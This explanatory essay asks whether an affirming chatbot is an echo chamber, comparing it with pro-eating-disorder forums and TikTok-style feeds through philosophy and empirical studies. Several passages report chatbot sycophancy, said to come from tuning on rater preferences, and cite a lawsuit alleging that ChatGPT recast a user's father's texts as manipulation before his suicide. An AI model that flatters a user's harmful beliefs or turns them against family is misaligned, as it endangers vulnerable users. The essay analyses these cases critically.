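# Affirming Chatbots, Pro-Eating-Disorder Communities and Recommendation Feeds: Is a One-to-One Conversation an Echo Chamber?

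## What do echo chamber, filter bubble and affirming chatbot mean?

An echo chamber is a social structure whose members hear mainly like-minded voices and learn to distrust outsiders. The term developed in discussions of talk radio, blogs and social media. Psychiatric researchers and ethicists now also apply it to chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language and often agree with their users. Agreement is most worrying when a person's belief endangers them. Online communities that promote eating disorders are an older example of this concern.

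Suppose a student, Nora, believes that eating less proves self-control. She says so on a forum whose members see an eating disorder as an achievement. Within the hour, several strangers reply that they agree, describe how they came to think the same, and warn her that her family will not understand. Later she opens a video app and lingers over a clip about discipline and thinness. The app then shows her more clips like it, all made by people who don't know she exists. At night she types the same thought to a chatbot, which writes a reply for her alone, praising her discipline.

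The forum, the video app and the chat might each leave Nora's belief a little firmer, which is why people use one word for all three. But on the forum, members replied to her, and she gained acquaintances who hold the belief. In the app, software selected a skewed sample of strangers' posts for her to see. In the chat, software wrote replies that restated her own idea in better prose.

### Basic terms

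Eating disorders are serious mental health conditions that involve obsessive thoughts and unhealthy behaviour around food, weight and body shape. In *Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Lerman, Karnati and colleagues (2023) list anorexia, bulimia and binge eating among them and report that eating disorders affect 24 million people in the United States. Anorexia, whose central feature is self-starvation, may have the highest death rate of any psychiatric disorder, according to Osler and Krueger (2021), in *ProAna Worlds*.

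A pro-eating-disorder community is an online group that presents an eating disorder as a goal or way of life rather than an illness. Groups centred on anorexia are commonly called "pro-ana". These communities began on dedicated websites, message boards and blogs, often behind passwords, and have since spread to open platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. Pro-recovery sites offer testimonials and encouragement to people trying to recover, though Osler and Krueger point out that many pro-ana sites also carry support for recovery. Lerman and colleagues explain the growth of pro-ana groups with the 3N model, which attributes radicalisation to a need to matter, a narrative that justifies extreme acts, and a network that validates that narrative.

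A recommendation feed, like the one in Nora's video app, is a stream of other people's posts, ranked for each user by predicted engagement. A language-model chatbot instead generates new text, a fragment at a time, from Nora's message and the conversation so far, so she cannot trace the reply to an author who once posted it. To build the chatbot, developers train a statistical model on a very large body of writing until it can predict how a passage continues, then tune it towards replies that human raters like.

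Companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or confidant. General-purpose chatbots can take on the same role, because any of them can play a persona, a character with a name and a manner. In *Fatal deception*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) reviews seven lawsuits against OpenAI. One alleges that ChatGPT presented itself to a user as a being named "SEL" and addressed him as "Brother Joseph". No court had ruled on the claim when Bélisle-Pipon wrote. He thinks the character more likely came from custom instructions and the memory feature than from any decision by the software.

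An affirming chatbot agrees with, praises or validates its user. Sycophancy is the tendency to do this more than is warranted. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to tuning chatbots on ratings from people who prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that public debate confuses these two problems. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear other views, though nobody may have meant to exclude them. Nguyen imagines getting all his news through friends who are reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear everything about the New York art scene but might miss his own country's slide into fascism. He is right to trust each friend, but together they don't cover everything he needs to know.

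Members of an echo chamber may hear other views, but they have learned not to believe them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members, by discrediting outsiders and inflating the standing of insiders. Members must share some core beliefs, which include reasons for keeping that gap. He builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose steady attacks on the mainstream media left listeners dependent on him and a few approved sources. Criticism can even strengthen an echo chamber, an effect Nguyen calls disagreement reinforcement. If a leader predicts that outsiders will call the group a cult, the accusation confirms the leader's prediction when it comes.

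Exposure to the missing facts and arguments can fix an epistemic bubble, but in an echo chamber it may achieve nothing or make matters worse, so escape depends on coming to trust someone outside it. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, whose father groomed him from childhood to be a neo-Nazi leader. Black began to change after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. In Nguyen's account, the person then goes through a "social epistemic reboot", suspending their old beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and starting again by giving every source a hearing. Nguyen admits that nobody yet knows how to build such trust reliably. His argument is largely conceptual, and its empirical support comes from radio audiences and a few life stories, so the claim that exposure backfires deserves less confidence than the distinction between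 bubbles and echo chambers.

Nora's forum looks like an echo chamber in this strict sense. Osler and Krueger apply Nguyen's definition to pro-ana sites and find that it fits. Many sites admit only the committed and expel people whom members suspect of pretending. Creed-like lists set out the shared values. Members believe that relatives and doctors cannot understand them, and they treat refusing pleas to eat as proof of strength, so each plea reinforces the belief it was meant to change. A ban on visiting the site could backfire in the same way, by becoming another test of will. Osler and Krueger therefore advise clinicians to respond to disclosures about these sites without judgement, and to recognise that members also find comfort and belonging there. They reason from posts and from other researchers' interviews, and do not measure how many members come to distrust their doctors.

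### Filter bubbles and clusters

Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" for the effect of automatic personalisation. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book, he contrasts it with partisan news. People who turn on Fox News have chosen a slant and can guess how it affects the coverage, while people whose results adapt to their past clicks made no such choice and can hardly see the slant from inside. Diggit Magazine's *Filter Bubble* adds that, in his account, each user is alone in the bubble, whereas a partisan channel's viewers share the same coverage. Nguyen treats the filter bubble as one kind of epistemic bubble because the software leaves voices out without discrediting them. The feed in Nora's video app may be a filter bubble.

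Researchers who study social networks often use "echo chamber" more loosely than Nguyen does. They map who follows, answers or shares whom, and look for clusters whose members mostly hear from each other. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes as typical a definition in which repeated contact with peers or sources of a similar leaning reinforces a person's opinion. This definition doesn't involve distrust, and the review also uses the term to cover Pariser's filter bubble.

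Whether researchers find echo chambers depends heavily on how they measure them. Among the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, those that measured homophily, the tendency of people to link up with others like themselves, often found echo chambers. Studies of what people see across all their media, such as surveys, tended not to. An earlier review of 55 studies, which they summarise, found a similar split. Studies that used records of online behaviour found echo chambers, while those that relied on people's own reports did not. Nguyen argues that when sceptical studies find that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites, this is evidence against epistemic bubbles but doesn't show whether either side believes what it reads there.

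### What the definition does to the answer

Nora's chat easily passes the loose test for an echo chamber if the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, because a source with a similar leaning is reinforcing her opinion through repeated contact. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* quotes Shomik Jain, a graduate student, who uses the term this way when he warns that people who outsource their thinking to a model over a long conversation may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. But a researcher who looks for clusters of people would find none in Nora's chat, because she is the only person in it.

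Pariser's filter bubble resembles a conversation with a chatbot in that it holds a single user and software shapes what she sees. The filtering fits less well, because a chatbot produces new statements instead of withholding some of what other people have said.

Nguyen's definition is the hardest to meet. One user and one program do not obviously make a community, and Nora has no membership to lose, since the chatbot would still answer her if she dropped her belief. Agreement alone gives her at most an epistemic bubble. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), which examines accounts of delusions that develop during chatbot use, finds that their central concern is the absence of the resistance other people normally offer to a strange idea. In Nguyen's terms, that absence is a feature of an epistemic bubble, whatever the accounts call it. The "echo chamber of one" that Au Yeung and colleagues describe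 also fits an epistemic bubble, because their description does not include distrust of outsiders. They mean a conversation that leaves the user's beliefs unchallenged and often reinforces them, and they contrast its two-way influence with the largely one-way relation between a user and a feed.

The verdict would change if the chatbot also turned its user against other people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. One complaint that Bélisle-Pipon discusses, over the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, alleges that ChatGPT recast his father's loving texts as emotional manoeuvring. Dismissing evidence falls short of discrediting a parent, though, and the allegation remains untested. These sources therefore suggest that a chatbot could turn a user against others, but provide little evidence of how often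 this happens.

Nguyen allows that an echo chamber can form without a malicious group behind it. In a footnote, he distinguishes the "social" echo chambers of his article from "personal" ones, which a person can build in good faith on subjects where no empirical test shows who is an expert. Morality and taste might be such subjects. Nora's belief is a mixed case. Doctors can test what restriction does to her body, but no test can show whether eating less is admirable. If she picks her advisers by whether they share that value, she could get stuck in a personal echo chamber without belonging to any community.

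Nora's confidence can grow without good reason in an echo chamber, a filter bubble or a conversation with an affirming chatbot. Nguyen describes someone who is sure that the Paleo diet is best and gathers trusted peers because they think so too. Their agreement then counts for little, since he chose them for it. The forum's members had to agree to stay, the app picked clips to match what Nora had watched, and the chatbot based its reply on her message, so hearing her belief from all three does not independently confirm it.

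### Are echo chambers bad in themselves?

Even if an affirming chatbot is an echo chamber, that may not make it harmful. Lackey (2021), in *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology*, argues that the structure of an echo chamber is not the problem. In her example, the problem with Donald Trump relying only on Fox News is that it is unreliable, not that it is his only source. Van Oosterum (2025), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, likewise finds nothing distinctively wrong with environments that create a gap in trust between insiders and outsiders.

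Carey and Ventham (2025) go further in *There is no fresh air*, arguing that people need echo chambers. They break the usual definitions into four elements: an enclosed social or informational structure, a shared core belief, repetition that amplifies the belief, and manipulation of trust. They then look for these elements in ordinary life. In their examples, a chemistry department shares a belief in science and dismisses a student's doubts as the result of watching bad videos, an LGBT group treats hostile voices as unreliable, and customers of a corner shop laugh at a man who says money isn't real. They argue that people don't have time to work out every question from first principles, so they rely on groups that treat some questions as settled.

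The corner shop example applies the idea too broadly. Nguyen means discrediting outsiders because they are outsiders, whereas the customers are laughing at a particular claim. The LGBT group is a stronger example, as Nguyen partly concedes when he writes that support for sexual orientation conversion therapy is enough for him to discredit someone on any social or moral topic.

A recovery group for people with eating disorders resembles the LGBT group. Its members may all believe that the disorder is an illness worth recovering from, repeat this to one another, and discount anyone who praises starvation. The group could count as an echo chamber by Carey and Ventham's four elements, but breaking it up for that reason would be perverse. Furman (2023), in *Epistemic Bunkers*, notes that people often build closed groups for safety, real or perceived, and safety is a plausible reason for a recovery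 group to exclude some voices.

Evidence from social media also suggests that content matters more than the mere existence of a like-minded group. After Babel's *How Social Media Pushes Vulnerable Teens Toward Eating Disorders* describes a later study, by Lerman and four colleagues, of eating-disorder discussions on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users sought support in similar ways on all three, but platforms with weaker moderation, especially Twitter/X, fostered groups that amplified pro-anorexia talk. The platforms differ in many ways besides moderation, so the comparison supports Lackey's view but doesn't prove it.

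Other philosophers reject this argument entirely. Ranalli and Malcom (2023), in *What's so bad about echo chambers?*, hold that echo chambers always damage their members' reasons, even when they lead to the truth, because members do not learn to answer challenges. Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, thinks that people should try to escape every bubble and echo chamber they are in. This is a fair warning for a recovery group, since someone who has only ever heard that recovery is worthwhile may have no answer ready when she comes across Nora's forum. But poorly defended reasons are a far smaller harm than self-starvation, and a group can strengthen them by practising replies to the arguments its members are likely to meet.

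### Feelings, beliefs and actions

"Affirming" can also mean different things when it describes a single reply. Suppose Nora tells the chatbot that she felt ashamed after dinner, that eating less proves her self-control, and that she plans to keep restricting. A reply can acknowledge that the shame is painful, endorse her belief about self-control, or endorse her plan by praising it. It can acknowledge the shame without endorsing the belief or the plan, because people can feel ashamed of things that are no cause for shame.

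Therapists rely on this separation. Bélisle-Pipon describes licensed psychotherapy as a balance between validating the patient's emotions and challenging distorted thinking. He cites dialectical behaviour therapy, which pairs emotional validation with problem-solving and work on change. Validation alone risks reinforcing the illness, and he fears that chatbots tuned for user satisfaction offer nothing else. His article is an opinion piece that draws on one side's legal complaints, so the clinical principle is better supported than his claim about how chatbots behave.

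In practice, sympathy can be hard to distinguish from agreement. A warm reply straight after Nora has described her plan may read as approval, even if it never mentions the plan. But a blunt correction that ignores her shame may confirm what the forum told her about outsiders. The same difficulty affects measurement. A study that scores every sympathetic reply as sycophancy will overstate the problem. If it counts only explicit agreement, it will miss replies that praise Nora's willpower and leave her belief unchallenged.

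## How do online pro-eating-disorder communities influence their members?

Besides agreeing with Nora, other members of her forum comfort her on bad evenings, post pictures for her to compare herself with, and ask how her plans are going. Researchers have studied such exchanges mainly by collecting public posts, so they know far more about what members do for one another than about how membership affects their health.

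### What members do for one another

Members often start to belong by adopting a label. On Twitter (now X), many put a community tag in their profile and ask strangers to become mutual followers. Lerman and colleagues (2023) examined 83,883 accounts that had posted pro-eating-disorder or self-harm terms and report that 17% labelled themselves as part of one of those two communities. This figure is rough because it double-counts accounts that used both labels, and the paper elsewhere gives much higher counts for the same labels without explaining the difference. A label may well make a belief harder to drop, because a member would also have to give up the name and the people who share it.

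Members also console each other when they vent. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, used language models to estimate the emotions in posts and replies. Posts in the eating-disorder groups on Twitter expressed more sadness, fear, anger and disgust than posts elsewhere, while the replies expressed more joy and love. The models can detect a kind reply, but not whether the reader felt better afterwards.

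This warmth may depend on the platform. *Tied In on TikTok* (Bickham, Chu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43,040 videos about eating disorders and more than 560,000 comments, sorting pairs of users by how often they had exchanged comments. Under recovery videos, the pairs who talked most were also the most positive. Under pro-eating-disorder videos, frequent contact was not linked to more positive comments, and people mostly traded information and compared bodies. This contrast is tentative because the sample held only 1,247 pro-eating-disorder videos against 22,425 about recovery, and the statistic used tends towards zero in smaller samples. The researchers also checked the software's labels by hand and found that a third of the videos it had marked as pro-eating-disorder were something else.

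Members share images of very thin bodies and say the images motivate them. In the 2023 Twitter data, tweets tagged with such material averaged about 100 to 130 retweets each, not far below random tweets from the same collection. But the images may mostly make members unhappy. Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks (2026) ran a seven-day diary study with 62 women who reported anorexia or bulimia and 81 who reported no eating disorder. After seeing images that celebrate thinness, women in both groups reported lower mood, lower self-esteem and more dissatisfaction with their bodies, and self-esteem fell more among those with an eating disorder. Comparing themselves with people they thought had better bodies accounted for part of the link. The researchers found no link between seeing the images and restrained eating on the same day.

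Members also announce goals for their bodies and post their progress so that others can hold them to those goals. Some look for a partner or coach to do this with. A public goal is harder to abandon than a private one because the member would have to explain giving up to people whose respect they want.

Making weight goals public invites competition. Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer (2021), in *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss*, followed a Reddit community whose members could display their current and desired weights beside their usernames when they commented. Over time, members' goals became more alike and, on average, lower. The researchers suggest that members adjusted their goals to the weights they saw beside other usernames or to the images members shared. Part of the convergence could be a statistical effect, since people who start with an unusually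 high or low goal tend to report a more typical one later. The average decline is harder to explain this way, and it meant that many members who lost weight got no closer to being satisfied.

Members advise each other on how to restrict food and keep relatives from noticing. This practical knowledge may be the most dangerous thing they exchange, because a belief like Nora's does less damage to someone who doesn't know how to act on it. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a 2018 paper that compares pro-eating-disorder sites with violent extremism, cites a Stanford study of eating-disorder patients aged 10 to 22. More than a third of the patients had visited such sites, and 96% of those visitors said they had learned new techniques there.

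These exchanges mean something different in a group that treats illness as an achievement. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a 2026 study of recovery content on TikTok, reports that early pro-ana groups praised behaviour that clinicians treat as symptoms. In such a group, comforting Nora after a hard day can amount to urging her to continue the behaviour. The study also describes how the message has since spread through mainstream social media in more diffuse forms, so people can now encounter it without joining a group.

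### The 3N model, step by step

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues developed the 3N model to explain how people become violent extremists. Researchers later applied it to conspiracy movements such as QAnon. Lerman and colleagues believe their 2023 study was the first to apply it to a mental health condition.

The model starts with the need to matter, or need for significance, which humiliation, rejection or stigma can leave unmet. For Nora, bullying or shame about her body might trigger this need and send her online for diet advice, where a feed may then lead her to a pro-ana group. The group offers her a way to matter again by giving her a reachable goal and a name to adopt.

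Nora also needs a narrative, as a violent extremist needs one to justify killing. Hers is that thinness is worth almost any sacrifice, so she sees hunger and secrecy as signs of commitment.

The network then separates her from people who don't believe this narrative and connects her with people who already do. Their support keeps her in the group, where she sees more harmful material and begins to post her own, which may attract the next newcomer. Lerman and colleagues call this a "harm spiral".

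Their evidence for each part is indirect. They infer the need for significance from goals, progress posts and profile labels, without asking anyone whether they felt they mattered. For the narrative, they counted tweets with tags that promote or enable disordered eating. They had no record of who followed whom, so they looked for the network by comparing how many followers an account had with how many accounts it followed. The ratio averaged 1.11 for accounts with the eating-disorder label, against about 52 for accounts that mentioned "diet" in their profiles. Mutual following would produce a ratio near one, but so would following a hundred people and being followed by a hundred different people. The diet accounts are also a poor comparison because they probably include businesses and minor celebrities with large audiences. The researchers call this follower comparison weak evidence.

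A deeper problem is that much of the model would fit a recovery group equally well. People who share a stigmatised illness have good reason to adopt a common name, follow each other and offer comfort, whatever they think of treatment. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that similar processes can produce "virtuous spirals", such as support groups for marginalised people. Helpful and harmful groups share the need and the network, so in the model most of the difference between them has to come from the narrative.

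Other accounts of radicalisation set out a fixed order of steps. Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism" has a ground floor and five floors above it, with fewer people on each. Those who reach the top first feel unfairly treated, then blame an enemy, accept a group's morality and finally turn to violence. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko object that few people follow such a path. They separate opinions and actions into two pyramids because most people with extreme opinions never act on them, and some people act before they hold strong opinions, drawn in by a friend or the hope of status.

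Their criticism applies to eating disorders too. Nora might join for company and pick up the belief later, or she might have been ill for years before she found the forum. The 3N model is compatible with this if its three parts can combine in any order. Lerman and colleagues present them as a sequence, but they analysed about six months of tweets in aggregate and did not follow individuals from one stage to the next.

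The word "radicalisation" puts people with an illness in the same category as terrorists, although they mostly endanger themselves. Lerman and colleagues raise this objection and reply that researchers already use the term for non-violent movements such as conspiracy theories, and that finding the same dynamics in such different groups shows how universal they are. This reply justifies comparing the groups more than it justifies using the word. Few patients would feel less stigmatised because the term also covers QAnon, and a patient who expects her doctor to see her as an extremist has another reason not to mention the forum. Researchers could call the same process group influence without weakening the model.

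### Clusters on Twitter

In the 2024 study, the platform comparison that After Babel describes, Lerman and colleagues examined the network more directly. They collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, posted between October 2022 and March 2023, by searching for terms about eating disorders, dieting, weight loss and body image. They linked pairs of users who had retweeted each other and ran an algorithm to find clusters with unusually many internal links. It found 402, and the 20 largest held 40% of the users and 71% of the tweets.

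To learn what the large clusters talked about, the researchers had GPT-4 write a one-sentence summary of 200 randomly chosen posts from each. Four of the ten largest clusters promoted eating disorders. One contained many posts in Spanish and another many in Portuguese. By the paper's counts, these four clusters held about 85,000 people, who made up 15% of all users and wrote about 40% of the tweets.

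Most retweets in the network stayed within the cluster they came from, whatever its subject. Members of the pro-anorexia clusters also often retweeted people in the other pro-anorexia clusters, but they had few links to the rest of the network. Users who discussed the keto diet, weight-loss drugs or body positivity were less isolated. Lerman and colleagues conclude that the pro-anorexia clusters form an echo chamber in the loose, network sense.

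Another large cluster, of about 22,000 users, criticized the pro-anorexia groups as toxic, fatphobic and harmful. Openly challenging a harmful view in this way is called counter-speech. In the network, the critics sat between the pro-anorexia clusters and everyone else. Software that scores toxic language often flagged their posts for swearing and insults, though the researchers judged that those posts posed little risk. A moderation system that removed the rudest messages could therefore silence the critics while leaving up polite messages that encourage starvation.

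The retweet network looks the same whether pro-anorexia users are in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble or in what he calls an echo chamber. They may never have seen the critics' posts, as in a bubble, or may have dismissed them because of who wrote them, as in an echo chamber.

### What retweets can show

People read many posts that they never retweet, so retweets don't show everything they read. Nora could read a recovery account every night without ever retweeting it. *Network structure and patterns of information diversity on Twitter* (2016) adopts the view that people on political Twitter read at least some posts from both sides but share only those that suit their own side.

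Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Retweets Amplify the Echo Chamber Effect*, found that looking only at the accounts people retweeted modestly exaggerated the echo chamber. They used data from 2014, when Twitter still showed every post from followed accounts in reverse chronological order, which let them reconstruct the timelines of more than 5,000 users. About 90% of users had retweeted fewer than a tenth of the accounts they followed. Among users with hardline political views, 51% of the political material from accounts they retweeted was hardline, compared with 46% from all the accounts they followed.

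Nobody has measured the size of that error for pro-ana groups. Rao and colleagues studied political users, most of them liberal, before Twitter began to rank posts by algorithm. The 2024 study also collected only tweets that contained its search terms, so a member who swapped posts about music or school with hundreds of other people would look more isolated than she was.

Lerman's team can therefore show whose messages members amplified, but not what members read or whether they distrusted outsiders. Some publicity has gone beyond what retweets alone can establish. In *How Online Echo Chambers Make Eating Disorders Worse*, a University of Southern California news article about related work by the team, Lee (2024) writes that people in these clusters saw few alternative viewpoints.

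### Reddit and TikTok under stricter moderation

The three platforms moderated pro-anorexia content differently. TikTok blocked searches for some pro-anorexia terms and sent users to mental health resources instead. Reddit relied on volunteer moderators and had banned pro-anorexia forums in 2018. Twitter prohibited posts that glorify self-harm, but the researchers could still find pro-anorexia posts with a simple search in March 2023.

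Lerman and colleagues compared the Twitter data with 14,816 TikTok videos and about 396,000 Reddit posts and comments. On Twitter, tags promoting eating disorders clustered densely with tags about self-harm and suicide. On TikTok, eating-disorder tags led more often to recovery and body positivity. On Reddit, eating-disorder forums had many links with forums about fitness, dieting and mental health. Reddit users still vented and comforted each other much as Twitter users did, which suggests moderation can remove harmful material without destroying support.

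The researchers' conclusion that weak moderation lets toxic groups form is plausible, but their comparison of platforms is weaker evidence for it than it seems. They linked Twitter users who had retweeted each other, but linked Reddit forums when someone in one had mentioned the other. They had also added 28 forums to their Reddit sample because they were highly connected to the ones already in it, so they were bound to find a well-connected network. They had no record of who interacted with whom on TikTok, so they could not look for communities there.

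Researchers who see only the posts that survive moderation can't learn from them what happened to the people whose posts were removed. Feldhege and colleagues report that new communities appeared almost immediately after Reddit banned the one they had studied, though administrators quickly removed most of them. Moderation can also affect people it isn't meant to target. Some TikTok users misspelled tags about recovery, apparently to get past the filters. Lerman and colleagues warn that very strict rules can silence personal stories and remove vital support. They cite *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020), which draws on two years of observing and interviewing people with eating disorders online.

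### Does joining make people ill?

In both studies, Lerman's team states that it has no evidence that joining pro-anorexia conversations causes an eating disorder or makes one worse. The researchers could not tell which users were ill and which were only talking about disordered eating. They still argue that the communities are harmful because they make disordered eating seem normal and may delay recovery. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but researchers can't test it with tweets.

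Feldhege and colleagues came closer to measuring the community's influence, because they followed the same people. They tracked the weights that 1,170 members reported over the 15 months before Reddit banned the community in November 2018. On average, members lost weight, including those who were already severely underweight. The most active members lost the most, while their model predicted that the least active would gain weight.

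Members who participated more lost more weight, as we would expect if the community causes weight loss. But people may also post more because their illness is getting worse. Many members had presumably joined because they wanted to lose weight, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who stayed away. It also left out about three-quarters of the members who displayed their details, nearly all because they had reported their weight only once. How much members participated did not predict how their goals changed, which counts somewhat against the idea that the group changes what people want. Feldhege and colleagues accept that their design cannot prove causation, yet they write that the results "strongly support" the detrimental effects of taking part. The results are alarming, but they don't separate the effect of the group from the course of the illness.

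*#ForYou?* (Blackburn and Hogg, 2024) tested the effect of brief exposure by randomly assigning 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch one of two sets of TikTok videos for seven to eight minutes. One group saw pro-anorexia material with some fitness content, and the other saw nature, cooking, animals and comedy. The women rated their body image on a nine-point scale before and after. The average fell from 4.10 to 3.66 in the pro-anorexia group and from 4.39 to 4.22 in the other. Acceptance of society's beauty standards rose slightly in the first group and fell slightly in the second.

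Random assignment makes it likely that the videos caused the difference between the groups, but the difference is small. The extra fall in body image was about a quarter of a point, and the type of video explained about 3% of the variation in how scores changed. Body image also fell after videos of animals and recipes, which suggests that answering the same questions twice made some women more critical of themselves, though Blackburn and Hogg note that those videos showed some human bodies too. Of the 838 women who agreed to take part, 555 did not finish. Most of them left before the video, during the questions about their bodies and eating, so the women most sensitive to the subject may be missing.

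The experiment also tested content without a community, since nobody replied to the participants, gave them a label or asked about their progress. It shows that the images alone can do some harm within minutes, but not how much the group adds over months.

Longer studies haven't settled the matter. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews the research on that platform and finds good evidence of short-term effects, but says it remains unclear whether sustained use makes symptoms worse. It describes a nine-month study of 229 Belgian girls that found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, though the study was too small to detect changes within individuals reliably. In a nine-week study of 252 female students, those who started with more disordered eating later engaged more with restrictive content, and both increased together. This fits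 the idea that illness leads people to the material and the material also worsens illness. *Navigating the Algorithm*, another 2026 review, cites evidence that social media use predicts later increases in adolescents' symptoms, partly through lower self-esteem, but adds that these studies cannot support a causal claim. All of this work concerns social media in general, and time on TikTok is a poor measure of involvement in a pro-ana group.

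This evidence supports the claim that these communities help prolong eating disorders more strongly than the claim that they cause them. People who are already unwell seem to seek out the communities, learn techniques there and find others who treat getting worse as progress.

### Support and its conditions

Members also find support in these communities that they may not find elsewhere. Earlier research summarised by Lerman and colleagues describes empathy, a safe place to vent, and information that helps people understand and manage their illness. Talking to people who recognise an eating disorder is a relief for someone who has hidden it from everyone she knows. Feldhege and colleagues call these benefits negligible compared with the risks, but they measured weight and not loneliness, so their study can't show whether the risks outweigh the benefits.

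However, Feldhege and colleagues cite research suggesting that members receive this support for following the group's unhealthy norms, and that it reinforces the disorder. If so, Nora's friends may support her more when her disorder is worse, and she could lose them by getting better. Lerman similarly told Lee that "the friends you make online can actually make your mental health worse."

Simply taking the community away is therefore risky. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* reports research suggesting that censoring or criminalising these sites further isolates people with eating disorders. Recovery groups could offer Nora company without the same conditions, and she may already know where to find them. In the Stanford study, a quarter of the young patients had visited both pro-eating-disorder and recovery sites.

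## How do recommendation feeds narrow what people see, and how large is the effect?

Nora had to join her forum, but she only had to linger over one clip about discipline and thinness for the video app to show her more. Unlike the retweet clusters on Twitter, such a feed doesn't depend on ties between users. Researchers have found large differences between the feeds of people with and without eating disorders. They know far less about how much of the difference the software causes, or whether the extra videos make anyone more ill.

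### How a feed picks the next video

A feed's software predicts how likely Nora is to engage with each post it could show her next, for instance by watching to the end. It shows her the post with the highest predicted likelihood, records what she does, and updates its predictions before it ranks the next posts.

On TikTok, the feedback loop starts almost at once. Griffiths and colleagues describe in their 2026 review of research on the app how a new user picks a few broad interests, such as comedy or fitness, and full-screen videos begin to play on a personalised "For You" page. The software records her likes, comments and shares, as well as how long she watches each video, whether she replays it and how fast she swipes it away. The average video lasts about 30 seconds and the feed never ends, so the loop can repeat more than a hundred times in an hour of viewing.

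Nora gives much of this information without choosing to. She has to press a button to like a clip, but just looking at one adds to its watch time. If a clip upsets her and she keeps watching, the software may record the same thing as it would if she enjoyed it.

### A simple model of the loop

In 2019, five researchers at DeepMind built a mathematical model of how such a loop could affect its user. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a person's interest in an item with a number, μ, which is positive if the item interests her and negative if it doesn't. The chance that she clicks on it is 1/(1 + e^−μ), so an interest of zero gives a 50% chance. Each time the feed shows her the item, her interest changes:

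μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δ if she clicks on it

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ − δ if she doesn't

Here t counts the rounds, and δ is how much one showing changes her interest. Her interest in an item changes only when the feed shows it, so her interest at the next round depends on her present interest and on what the feed shows.

For example, suppose Nora's interest is 0.4 for dieting videos and 0.2 for baking videos, and δ is 0.5 for both. The feed shows whichever type she is more interested in, and watching a video counts as a click.

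In the first round, the feed shows Nora a dieting video. She has a 60% chance of watching it and does, so her interest in dieting rises to 0.9. She then has a 71% chance of watching the second dieting video, and watching it raises her interest to 1.4. She has an 80% chance of watching the third, and watching that raises her interest to 1.9. Her interest in baking is still 0.2 because the feed has never shown her a baking video. The gap between the two interests has grown from 0.2 to 1.7 in three rounds, although nobody set out to promote dieting.

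Chance matters a great deal at the start. If Nora had skipped the first video, her interest in dieting would have fallen to −0.1, and the feed would have shown her a baking video next.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a larger version with 100 items, showing five at each of 5,000 steps. The value of δ varied between items and was sometimes negative, meaning that clicking reduced the simulated user's interest. They tried five ways of choosing items. Four soon narrowed both the selection and the user's strongest interests to the five items for which clicking increased interest most. The fifth, which chose items at random, kept the selection broad. The user's interests still drifted towards extremes, but much more slowly.

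The paper calls the narrow selection a "filter bubble" and the reinforced interest an "echo chamber". It uses "echo chamber" loosely, since a reinforced interest involves no distrust and no other people.

The best remedies in the simulation were to keep trying items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that no item came up too often. TikTok has a constant supply of new videos, but these don't necessarily count as new items, because an item in the model can be a whole category. A feed that shows Nora a new dieting clip every time is still showing her the same category.

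The model shows that a feedback loop can drive a user's interest to an extreme, but it doesn't show that this happens in real feeds. Jiang and colleagues used no data from real people and chose a rule that guaranteed this result. Their appendix works through another rule, μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, for an item that the feed shows in every round. If k is 0.5 and b is zero, an interest of 0.4 grows to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.35, and keeps growing. If k is −0.5 and b is 1, the same interest grows to 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, and levels off at 2. Whether a feed drives Nora's interest to an extreme therefore depends on how she responds to repetition, and researchers can't observe her interest directly to find out.

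### Learning a taste or changing it

In the worked example, the videos changed Nora's interest. The software might instead have been learning about an interest she already had. Suppose her interest in dieting videos is always 1.9, whatever she watches. The software starts with an estimate of 0.4 and raises it by 0.5 each time she watches a dieting video.

| Round | What happens | Software's estimate afterwards | Nora's interest if the feed is only learning it | Nora's interest if the feed is changing it |
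|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | She watches a dieting video | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | She watches a dieting video | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | She watches a dieting video | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Nora watches the same three videos in both cases, so the company's records are identical and can't show on their own whether she already had the interest or the feed created it. To tell which happened, researchers have to change the feed while keeping the person's starting interest the same. Most research on eating disorders and feeds has not done this.

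### What TikTok delivers to people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Melbourne, is the most detailed comparison. The researchers analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 people without one. They looked for videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for "toxic" (pro-anorexia) eating-disorder videos.

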